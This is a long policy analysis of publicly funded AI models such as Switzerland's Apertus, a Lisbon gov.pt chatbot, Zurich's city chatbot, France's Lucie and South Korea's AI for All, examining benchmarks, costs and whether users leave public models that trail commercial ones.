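A government can also improve its position with suppliers without training a model. Redbox let officials switch between three companies' models in the same interface, so changing supplier would have required little staff retraining. Britain gave up this advantage when it closed Redbox. By May 2026 its ministers were renegotiating major technology contracts and had paused a strategy on when to build and when to buy, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Meinhardt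 and colleagues recommend open-source AI as a way to widen a government's choices without losing access to the frontier. An agency with an open-weight model ready on machines it controls can keep working if a supplier cuts it off, and can use that in negotiations.

The fallback would have to be good enough for staff to accept, though perhaps not as good as the product it replaces. In the official evaluation of France's AI Assistant, DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), 57 per cent of the testers surveyed in the economic and justice ministries said that other AI tools met their needs better, but 56 per cent said that the Assistant had led them to use foreign services such as ChatGPT less often at work. The respondents were mostly senior staff reporting on their own habits, so the true shift could be smaller.

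## The case for public models that do not compete head-on

The developers of Apertus think public AI should not be measured against the best commercial assistants, the standard used both by people who want a public frontier model and by people who want governments to buy one. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," said Imanol Schlag, a project leader, when CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, announced version 1.5. He described the aim as trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on.

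Companies already give away general assistants, so a public one would add little. They rarely offer a model whose whole development outsiders can inspect, or one that works well in a language with few speakers, and a public body can supply both without matching the companies' budgets. Once a model reaches a certain quality, further improvement also makes little difference to many office tasks. An organisation that has tested a model for one task and built software around it has less reason to switch than a person choosing a chatbot.

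If this is right, the first two premises of the argument against public models are false. The people who matter don't compare Apertus with ChatGPT, and its funding doesn't depend on a mass audience.

Apertus still has competitors, since developers can choose Qwen or Google's Gemma instead. The project's technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), says that fully open models trail open-weight ones and that Apertus exists to close this gap.

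### How Apertus was built

Two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Apertus project with CSCS. The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence also took part, and the Swiss Confederation provided funding, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). On 2 September 2025 the partners released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters under a licence that allows commercial use. Martin Jaggi, quoted by Swisscom (2025), hoped to provide a "blueprint" for developing a trustworthy and sovereign model. The launch announcement, EPFL's *Apertus*, called Apertus a building block for chatbots, translation systems and educational tools.

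The team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text, under unusually strict rules. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what to leave alone. The team applies these instructions retroactively, discarding copies of pages collected before a site opted out. It also filters out personal information and excludes paywalled material and datasets with restrictive licences.

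The Apertus team also tries to stop its model from memorising training text. A model normally learns to predict every token in a text. The team uses a method called Goldfish loss, which skips a random subset of tokens, so the model is never trained to reproduce a whole passage word for word.

The opt-out rule is less demanding than it may sound, because the team treats a site with no known objection as free to use. In one large collection of web pages with images, the rule removed about 2 per cent of the material. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were in the team's database would have removed about 96 per cent. The team can't apply opt-outs to some image collections because they don't record which page a picture came from, and it notes this in its public records.

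Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that about 40 per cent of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for current models generally. Swissinfo counts more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects, while the technical report gives a figure of over 1,000.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team continued training the first models instead of starting again. It added the ability to understand images and audio, an optional mode for working through harder problems, and support for inputs four times as long. It also published a charter of the values that guide the model's answers. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of following instructions rose from 65 to 88 per cent, close to the 91 per cent of Google's smaller open-weight Gemma 4 31B.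 The gap in mathematics is still wide. Apertus improved from 34 to 64 per cent on a test called MATH-500, but Gemma scored 96. With version 2.0 due in 2027, the team cut short the larger model's training to free computing for its next project.

### A foundation for others to adapt

Within weeks of the launch, some users were calling Apertus "unusable". Oleg Lavrovsky, its community lead, told Swissinfo that it was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for companies, institutions and researchers to adapt. This is consistent with what the makers said at launch, so it isn't an excuse invented afterwards. But the project's success therefore depends on what other people build on it.

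Besides the 70 or so deployments, Lavrovsky knows of more than 100 derivative versions. Downloads rose from four million at the first anniversary to six million by late October, when Swissinfo reported that Apertus had overtaken the French company Mistral.

Downloads can overstate or understate use. An automated system may fetch a new copy every time it starts on a new machine, so one small project can account for thousands of downloads. Some people try a model once and delete it. But an agency can also download a model once and serve it to 10,000 employees. People who use Apertus through a third-party website, or Mistral's models through its own assistant, add nothing to the count. Four million downloads and 70 known deployments work out to about 57,000 downloads per deployment, which suggests the two figures are only loosely related.

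The number of derivatives has similar limits, because a derivative can be a working product or a weekend experiment. Lavrovsky acknowledges that it is still unclear how far the model's potential turns into actual use. The number of people who still use an Apertus product after several months would be a better measure of that use than any of these figures.

### Translation in Ticino

The canton of Ticino's needs are the closest match so far to what Apertus does well. The cantonal administration works in Italian and translates documents to and from German, French, Spanish, Romanian and Ukrainian, among other languages. Many of these documents contain private information. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that staff may use online tools such as DeepL, but must sometimes anonymise a document by hand first. A translation tool in the canton's own data centre removes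 that step, so it can save time even if it translates no better than DeepL.

Artificialy, a local company, built the tool from the smaller Apertus model. It trained the model further on increasingly selective translation data, and finished with human translations and feedback from people. In the company's own benchmark, the results were as follows:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before further training | 90% |
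| Meta's Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B, after further training | 94% |

The further training added four points, twice the difference between the best and worst of the unmodified models. This supports the case for adapting a modest model to one job, but it doesn't show that Apertus was the best starting point. Llama Scout might have improved just as much with the same training.

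The canton had other reasons for its choice. Artificialy's earlier tool ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral whose training data is not public. Rudi Belotti of the canton's computing centre said that a public administration should use ethical software, and that Apertus was trained on data released for the purpose. The canton planned to start with about 100 employees who translate every day and collect their feedback. That feedback would be better evidence than a supplier's benchmark. According to Swissinfo, the migration office benefits most.

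Other users also have a specific reason to want an open model. Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news for its daily newsletter. Its journalists can also search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position, which would otherwise take days. These are good uses, but none would reach a large share of the Swiss population. The digital agency Liip, which tested Apertus in a Zurich city chatbot, has not yet used it for clients.

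### Adapting and serving models made by others

A public body can avoid the race more completely by leaving training from scratch to others. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts several models, so when a better one appears, the project can start again from that model without paying for all of its training. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the team chose Apertus for one version because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

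Running an adapted model (inference) still costs money. Elkins (2025) points out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that research funders sometimes pay for training but much less often for inference. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility tries to fill this gap for Apertus with donated computing, so that people without their own graphics chips can use the model.

Two newer services also offer Apertus to the public. One is Alpha Chat, a prototype from Current AI, which was founded at the 2025 Paris AI summit to build a public alternative to proprietary AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The other is Proton's assistant Lumo, whose users decide whether to share feedback with the researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). But people can easily compare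 an Apertus chatbot with ChatGPT, which puts Apertus's makers back in the competition they wanted to avoid.

A narrower public service is easier to defend. Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025 that helps people with more than 2,300 public services, from passports to registering a birth. A large technology company supplies it. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* describes a competing chatbot that António Branco and six colleagues at the University of Lisbon built with the state agency responsible for the portal.

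The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from gov.pt and made the paragraphs searchable. When someone asks a question, the system finds up to ten relevant titles, and the model uses them to determine whether the question is about public services. If it is, the system retrieves up to three relevant pages, and the model writes an answer based on them. Otherwise, the model responds that the question is outside its area and suggests rephrasing it.

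The main version uses Gervásio 70B, which is Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training in Portuguese. The team stored the model's parameters at lower precision so that it fits in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The researchers put together 146 direct questions to compare the systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated three wordier versions of each, and the researchers chose one and edited it if needed. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 5 for similarity to a reference answer. A separate test used 61 requests that a government chatbot should refuse, such as requests to tell a dirty joke or diagnose depression.

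| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with page retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Existing gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with page retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The Lisbon system and the commercial one perform almost equally well. On direct questions, retrieving the right pages added 0.61 points to Gervásio's score, whereas the extra training in Portuguese added only 0.24 to Llama's. So for this kind of service, a good search system may matter more than a better model. The Lisbon system's most common serious error was excessive caution. It wrongly treated 6 per cent of legitimate questions as outside its area. The study had no human raters and used Llama 3.3 itself as the judge, which might favour answers from a model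 derived from it.

The service ran on modest hardware, one machine with ten Nvidia L40 graphics chips, but it was slow. The typical wait for 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, was 23 seconds with 100 simultaneous users and a minute with 500. The 8-billion-parameter version took about a second with 100 users, but its answers were much worse. An agency could buy more machines, and the researchers conclude that the costs are "comfortably within reach". But they give no prices for chips, electricity or staff, so the evidence that the service is affordable is weaker than the evidence that it is viable.

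The system is sovereign in that the agency would control the machines and its own copy of the model, but it still depends on Meta for the underlying model. Elkins notes that the Llama licence is restrictive and explicitly revocable. If Meta has ended the Llama family, the Lisbon team will eventually have to move to another developer's model. Switching would be far cheaper than training a model, but it relies on somebody continuing to release good ones.

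### Whether the niche will last

A specialised public model may lose its advantage as general models get better at the same task. This may already be happening with translation between Switzerland's larger languages. Xu and colleagues tested models on Swiss government texts in German, French, Italian and English, and Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher than Apertus 1.5 8B in all twelve translation directions, by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 100. Gemma also did better on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, scoring 78 per cent against 70 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus.

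Romansh is different. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a human one. Rumantsch Grischun is the standard written form of Romansh, and Sursilvan is one of its regional varieties.

| Translation | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Rumantsch Grischun | 56.0 | 65.7 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| German to Sursilvan | 51.4 | 62.2 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
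| English to Swahili (Kenya) | 50.7 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| English to Tamil | 46.0 | 40.8 | 53.4 | 54.9 |

Apertus improved more in Romansh than Gemma did, even though the newer Gemma is a much bigger model, so this niche has grown. Bilingual raters who didn't know which model had produced each text gave Apertus's Sursilvan translations 77.1 out of 100, up from 51.8, though the team recruited the raters from its own members and contacts. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers attributes the progress partly to training material and research from its work with the University of Zurich, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com.

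The results for Swahili and Tamil suggest that a public model can't rely on the number of languages in its training data. Apertus became worse at both, while Gemma's lead grew. An advantage seems to last where developers collect good material that companies have neglected and deliberately train the model on it. Because the Apertus team publishes its data, Google could train on the same material. Romansh speakers would gain from that, and the public money would have served its purpose, but Apertus would lose one of its clearest advantages.

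Defenders of specialised models can reply that some data must stay on an organisation's own computers, while the most capable models run only on computers that their makers or cloud companies control. A migration office with confidential files may be unable to use such a model, however good it becomes, and would then have to choose among models it can run itself.

This is a good argument for a local service, but a weaker one for a publicly built model. Gemma and Qwen can also run in a canton's data centre, as Mixtral did in Ticino. Apertus 8B needs less hardware than Gemma 4 31B, but companies release small models too. They mostly don't release their training data, though, so an office that insists on inspecting it has few alternatives to Apertus. Ticino could insist on this with little loss of performance, because Apertus did about as well as Llama Scout even before Artificialy adapted it.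 Its decision therefore doesn't show how much worse a model the canton would accept in order to know what went into it.

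## Do users leave a public model that trails?

The case against public models assumes that people compare them with commercial ones and leave if the public models are less capable. A proper test would follow the same users of a public model for months, record what else they used, and check whether more of them left as the capability gap grew. We found no published study of this kind. Even basic data on how Apertus performs in real use are rare, according to the Swiss digital agency Liip (2026), which has run the model in a Zurich city chatbot since September 2025.

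The premise therefore rests on indirect evidence. People move easily between commercial chatbots, and they tend to prefer the better answer when they see two side by side. Neither fact shows how people treat an assistant they use through a city website or a school account. South Korea's AI for All could provide better evidence once it has been open a few months.

### Apertus and OpenAI's models in Zurich

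ZüriCityGPT answers questions about Zurich, such as when the city collects waste paper. Like the Lisbon system for gov.pt, it retrieves official pages and has a language model answer from them. Liip runs the main version on an OpenAI model and a separate open-source version on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

Liip updated the models in both versions in July 2026. It installed Apertus 1.5 the day after its release, and a week later it moved the main version to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. The comparison is therefore with a cheap commercial model that is much less capable than the frontier models.

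Liip's software scores each answer from 1 to 6. Liip counts anything above 2 as acceptable and anything above 3 as good. A separate faithfulness score measures how closely the answer sticks to the city's documents. In a post on the upgrade, Liip (2026) gave these results for questions from real users:

| Model | Period in 2026 | Answers scored | Acceptable | Good | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
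| Apertus 1.0 | January to June | 1,466 | 91.5% | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 25 July to 14 August | 287 | 87.1% | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | January to June | 3,935 | 98.7% | 70.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31 July to 14 August | 216 | 99.1% | 86.6% | 0.84 |

Apertus improved a lot, but so did its rival. The gap in good answers narrowed only from 30 points to 27, and with so few answers from the newer models, that change could easily be chance.

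On 7 August one person also put the same 20 questions to both versions, repeating a test that Liip had run on the older models:

| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.40 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| Acceptable | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| Good | 65% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Luna scored higher on six questions and Apertus 1.5 on two, with 12 ties. In the earlier round, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on nine and Apertus 1.0 on three, with eight ties.

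Finally, Liip compared the two versions on 25 questions from real users. Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.92 and Luna 5.08. Of Apertus's answers, 96 per cent were acceptable and 76 per cent were good, while Luna's were all acceptable and 92 per cent were good. Apertus scored 0.59 for faithfulness and Luna 0.83.

Liip concludes that quality is equivalent on most questions. That fits the 12 ties, but Luna gave more good answers in all three comparisons, by 16 to 27 points.

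Some of this gap has little to do with Apertus itself. Apertus tokens cost Liip about four times as much as Luna's, so Liip keeps the cost per question similar by giving Apertus 16,000 tokens of city documents and Luna 32,000. The two versions also use different software to find and rank the documents. When someone asked for Zurich's population, the Apertus version's search ranked long reports from 2010 to 2013 above current pages, and these reports took up much of the 16,000 tokens. Apertus also scored 6 when asked the city's age in German but 2 in English, which Liip again blames mostly on the search software. A city could replace this software and keep the model.

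The automated scores are also questionable. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.0 gave a name that Liip calls outdated and scored 3. Version 1.5 responded that it couldn't find the name and scored 2, though a city might well prefer that answer.

Liip's figures for Apertus 1.0 are also hard to reconcile. In an earlier post, Liip reported that 59 per cent of answers were good in October 2025 and 63 per cent in June 2026, but its later post gives an average of 40 per cent for January to June. If version 1.0 really scored near 60 per cent, version 1.5 improved little on this measure.

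These tests measure the quality of answers, so they don't show whether anyone left. Over eight months the main version had more than 39,000 conversations and the open-source version 3,400, but they have separate web addresses and Liip presents one as the main service, so the difference is weak evidence of what people prefer. Liip hasn't reported how many users of either version came back. It can swap models without changing the rest of the system, so it could measure this fairly easily by randomly assigning visitors to a model and counting how many return to each.

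### How long people stay with any chatbot

People leaving a public model wouldn't by itself show that its capability gap drove them away, because most people leave commercial models too. In *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that the web traffic firm Similarweb estimates six-month retention of new users at claude.ai has risen from 25 to 45 per cent. More than half of the newcomers to one of the most capable assistants therefore still left within six months. A public chatbot that kept 40 per cent of its new users would be doing about as well as claude.ai.

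In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found similar rates on OpenRouter, a service that lets people use hundreds of models through one account. They grouped users by the month in which they started using a model and counted how many were still active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, which was among the highest rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no group that lasted.

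Aubakirova and colleagues think a model keeps its users when it is the first to solve a problem, because people then build their systems around it. If so, a public model that trails would rarely win lasting users, since another model would usually have solved their problem already. The reasoning is partly circular, though, because they treat users staying as a sign that the model solved something new. They also report that open models tend to lose share when their developers stop improving them, which is closer to what we would expect if users leave a public model that trails.

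Some DeepSeek users left and came back a few months later, so a departure isn't always final. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models more than most people do. Staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the report.

People can also start using a second chatbot without giving up the first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82 per cent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 53 per cent at least three. Respondents were recruited mainly through technology forums, and about 80 per cent used AI chatbots daily, so the figures for the general public are probably lower. The survey was also run only once, so it can't show how long people kept each assistant.

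The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, suggests that chatbot use extends beyond enthusiasts. It estimates that the average share of people using chatbots across the countries it covers rose from 18 to 28 per cent during 2025. It counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people who visit other chatbot sites almost always visit one of these three too.

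A public chatbot would therefore probably be a second or third tool for most of its users. That makes them less likely to leave entirely, but it also makes reach a weak measure of success. Someone who asks ChatGPT 50 questions a month and a public assistant one counts equally towards the reach of both, so a public service could keep almost all its users while losing most of their questions.

Developers spread their work across models less. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports, from OpenRouter data up to April 2026, that only 36 per cent of applications used two or more models in the latest month. In the median application, one model handled all the text. This helps a project such as Apertus keep the developers it already has, but makes it harder to win over those who have built on Qwen.

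### The surge in visits to Chinese chatbots

The best-documented case of people quickly taking up a new chatbot came after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, used Similarweb's estimates of visits from 135 countries to the sites of seven American and 13 Chinese chatbot providers. Monthly visits to the Chinese sites rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of all visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent. By August 2025 their share had fallen to about 6 per cent.

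Visits to American chatbots kept growing during the surge, so evidently many people tried DeepSeek without giving up the chatbots they already used. The later fall in the Chinese sites' share exaggerates how many visits they lost. Their 6 per cent of August's 8.2 billion visits was about 490 million, roughly a third fewer than in February but more than three times as many as in December. Even if they had kept all 763 million of their February visits, their share would have fallen to about 9 per cent because the whole market grew. A public chatbot could lose share in the same way without losing any users.

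Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that people had avoided Chinese chatbots mainly because the chatbots were less capable, and that switching is easy once a rival is good enough. They reached this conclusion largely by elimination, after finding that differences in price, language support and diplomacy explained little of the pattern. They didn't test other possible causes, such as the publicity around R1. They also found larger gains in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China, so capability wasn't the only influence.

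The study also does not explain why visits fell after February. DeepSeek may have slipped behind newer American models, which would fit the premise, or many people may have visited only out of curiosity. The data leave out phone apps and copies of DeepSeek's models that people run on their own machines.

Models can gain ground with developers after losing some of the public's attention. Chinese models processed about 5.16 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, against 2.7 trillion for American ones, according to figures from February 2026 reported by CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. This doesn't mean that more people had switched, because a few automated programs can use a great many tokens.

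### Capability and the other reasons for leaving

A government that wants to keep its users needs to know how much a better model would help. The website LMArena helps separate the quality of a model's answers from the influence of brand, price and habit. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the answer they prefer before learning which model wrote each.

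In a preliminary paper, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed about 85,000 of these comparisons. Models with higher scores on standard tests won somewhat more often. The estimates imply that if two models are otherwise alike but one scores ten points lower on a combined index, the weaker model would win about 42 per cent of the votes in which people chose a winner.

Caoui also estimated how much users gained from the new models that appeared between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of the average gain, and the rest came from style, such as tone, readability and formatting. The share due to intelligence was 71 per cent for coding but a little over half for practical advice. A public chatbot for everyday questions could therefore partly compensate for lower intelligence by presenting its answers better. However, these estimates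 come from votes on mostly single exchanges, and someone who prefers one answer may not switch assistants.

People sometimes stay with a less capable model. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because many users preferred its style. Caoui cites research by Nagle and Yue, who found that OpenRouter users kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. But in both cases users were loyal to established commercial products, and a new public model has no such loyalty to rely on.

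Part of that loyalty may come from habit. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 72 per cent of ChatGPT's users said it was their first AI chatbot. These users gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5 for satisfaction, while those who had started with another chatbot gave it 2.82. Some of this difference probably arises because the survey covered current users, and people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it. Governments can also create defaults, as Microsoft did with Copilot, for instance by putting an assistant into school accounts or a tax portal.

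Product features can draw users away from a public model even when the underlying models are equally good. Wang and Siler-Evans note that ChatGPT's traffic rose significantly when OpenAI added image generation in March 2025. When Awan and colleagues asked which feature people most wanted, 25 of 159 answers were image or video generation, 19 were long-term memory and 14 were better factual accuracy. People also care about accuracy, since made-up facts were the most common complaint. But a public body that spends only on improving its model could still lose users if its chatbot lacks features such as long-term memory.

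A low price gives a public chatbot little advantage with the general public, because about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Paying users are more sensitive to price. In the survey, 20 per cent of the 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by 25 per cent, though people don't always do what they say they would.

Cost matters more to the organisation running the service than to its users. In the Zurich chatbot, Apertus received half as much source material as Luna because its tokens were more expensive, which probably made its answers worse. An agency could also drop a public model because of its cost even if users were happy with the answers.

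### Lucie's two days online

France's Lucie shows how a publicly funded chatbot can damage its reputation before it has gained users. The French software company Linagora developed it with the OpenLLM-France community and with support from President Macron's France 2030 investment programme (CNN, 2025). Linagora said the blue, white and red shawl in Lucie's logo expressed a "sovereign French personality".

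The chatbot Lucie opened to the public on 23 January 2025, less than three weeks before Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris. It was offline two days later, according to *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, a written question from the parliamentarian Sabatou to the education minister. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron-backed AI chatbot pulled for producing nonsensical answers* reports that Lucie had called cow's eggs a healthy food and given 17 as the answer to 5 × (3 + 2).

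People immediately compared Lucie with commercial chatbots. One critic said it hadn't even reached the level of the first versions of ChatGPT, according to the French press article *Les concepteurs de Lucie, une IA française destinée à l'éducation*. An education ministry account had announced that Lucie should be adapted for education during 2025, which made its errors look worse.

Linagora replied that Lucie was an early-stage academic research project and that the company had launched the chatbot prematurely. The model's technical paper, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), also describes the work as the first steps in a larger programme. It says the team lacked the time and staff to collect some of the data they needed, and was planning better-aligned versions with more partners.

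The Lucie episode supports the premise that users compare public models with commercial ones, since people judged a research model against ChatGPT as soon as they could use it. It is much weaker evidence that they would leave a competent model that was a year or two behind, because Lucie failed at simple arithmetic, which people expected any chatbot to handle. The national symbols and the ministry's announcement probably did further harm by making an experiment look like a finished product. Nobody knows how many users would have stayed, because Linagora withdrew Lucie before they had time to form a habit.

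The OpenLLM-France initiative survived. LINAGORA (2026) was still presenting it in January 2026, and the group has since released a successor model called Luciole. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*, the team trained it on about 5 trillion tokens, 30 per cent of them French, using the public supercomputer Jean Zay and France 2030 funding. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* says that the version trained to follow instructions performs about as well as other open models of its size, though the developers advise thorough testing before industrial use.

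In the summer of 2026 that version had 388 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies listed on Hugging Face offered it. Public funding has continued despite the ridicule and the lack of visible users. But the research grant had already begun when the technical paper came out in March 2025, so the state may only have been honouring a commitment, and it might not be as patient with a service meant for the whole population.

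## South Korea's free national AI service as a test

Most of the people AI for All hopes to attract already know ChatGPT, and officials will judge the service largely by how many people use it. It is therefore a more direct test than Apertus or Lucie could be of whether users leave a weaker public service.

### Three services under one brand

The three groups of companies behind AI for All have built separate services, which 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, describes, and they use different mixtures of Korean models:

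| Lead company | Service | Main ways to use it | Models include |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A-dot All | Phone calls, text messages, app | SK Telecom's A.X K2 |
| Kakao | Toktok Baksa ("Dr Toktok") | The messaging app KakaoTalk | Kakao's Kanana, LG's K-Exaone |
| KT | Ieum Cube | App, the web portal Daum, television | Models from Upstage and Motif |

All three groups plan links to government services. SK Telecom's group is working on issuing 83 kinds of official certificate, KT's wants to alert people to benefits they can claim, and Kakao's wants to let them apply for public services inside a chat. ChatGPT can explain how to get a certificate but can't issue one. Working links would give people a reason to use AI for All even if its models are weaker.

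Many of them won't be ready in December, though. According to *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026), the first versions will mainly be general chatbots. Specialised agents, which carry out tasks such as booking train tickets, will follow from 2027. So for the first few months, the services will compete with ChatGPT mostly at what it already does well.

### What "free" and "domestic" mean

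South Korea's science ministry promised a free chatbot without usage limits (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). It wants to reduce reliance on foreign services, which restrict their free versions and could raise prices or withdraw at any time. About 21 million of the country's 23 million generative AI users rely on free versions of foreign services, according to ministry figures (김, 2026, *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*). Unlimited use could attract people who keep reaching the limits on those versions, even if the public chatbot's answers are slightly worse.

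The basic functions must be free, but companies may charge for advanced ones. AsiaOne reports that two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung suggested that the service could pay people a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI, rather than being completely free. These records would give Korean developers some of the feedback that commercial laboratories get from their users, but collecting them might deter people who chose a domestic service for privacy.

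Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, explains that at least 50 per cent of the AI models the companies use must be domestic ones whose developers trained them independently, and at least 30 per cent of usage must go to domestic models made by other companies. The companies therefore can't simply use whichever model is best. The 30 per cent rule stops a large company from using the subsidy only to promote its own model.

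*흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다* (이, 2026) reports that officials will probably measure these shares in output tokens and check them against the services' logs. A service that produces a billion tokens a day would then need at least 500 million from independently trained Korean models and 300 million from other companies' Korean models. Some applicants added the two shares and concluded that a fifth of the output could come from foreign models. The ministry's Gong Jin-ho corrected them, saying that a company may use a foreign model only for advanced functions that domestic models can't manage, and as little as possible.

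Each service has to decide which model answers each question, and the quotas may sometimes force it to choose a weaker one. So if AI for All trails ChatGPT, part of the gap may come from the quotas rather than from the quality of the best Korean model.

### How the government picks its national models

Most of the Korean models come from a separate competition, the national foundation model project, which started with five teams in 2025. The government gives the teams computing power and eliminates some of them after each round.

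Teams may borrow ideas from published designs, but they must train their models themselves, starting with untrained parameters. The rule caused a dispute in January 2026, when the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. Naver's model used trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the component that converted images into a form the language model could use. Naver argued that it had built the core of the model itself and could replace the component. The ministry decided that using another developer's trained weights broke the rule.

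Naver had a reasonable point, since a country doesn't become dependent on Alibaba by using a part that it can replace. But if the ministry had accepted one borrowed component, it would have had to decide how many were too many. The rule can also make a team spend months rebuilding something it could have downloaded, which doesn't directly benefit users. The strongest case for doing so is that the country may one day lose access to foreign models.

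NC AI also went out in January, and the start-up Motif Technologies later joined through an additional call. In August the ministry compared the four remaining teams and published the best score in each category, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reports alongside the averages:

| Evaluation | Marks available | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
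| Korean benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while Motif was eliminated even though it led on the international benchmark. *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* (정, 2026) reports that, according to vice-minister Ryu Je-myung, the evaluators rated Motif's model lower than the others for usability. The government was evidently willing to give up some measured capability for a model that people found easier to use. KT's group had already chosen Motif as a supplier, so the start-up's models may still reach the public through AI for All.

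*국가대표 AI 먼저 써 봤더니..."취지 환영, 이용 유인·안전성은 과제"* (이, 2026) describes the panel that gave the public's marks. More than 480 people applied within a day, and the organisers chose 200 at random within quotas for age and sex. Between 8 and 11 August, 185 of them tried the four models on a computer, with suggested prompts, and gave each model an overall mark. They tested only text, so a model gained nothing from being able to make images.

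One panellist, who rarely used ChatGPT, wanted a clearer reason to keep using Korean AI. Another had expected better creative writing in Korean, and a third asked a model to play a character, which got it to swear.

The panel's average score of 7 out of 10 suggests that its members found the models acceptable. The score doesn't show whether they would choose one of these models over ChatGPT, because the organisers didn't include a foreign model for comparison. Adding one without telling the panel which it was would have taken little extra effort and shown how large the capability gap looks to ordinary users.

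### What the minister promises and what people expect

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, soon went beyond his estimate of almost 90 per cent and promised services as good as those of global companies, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

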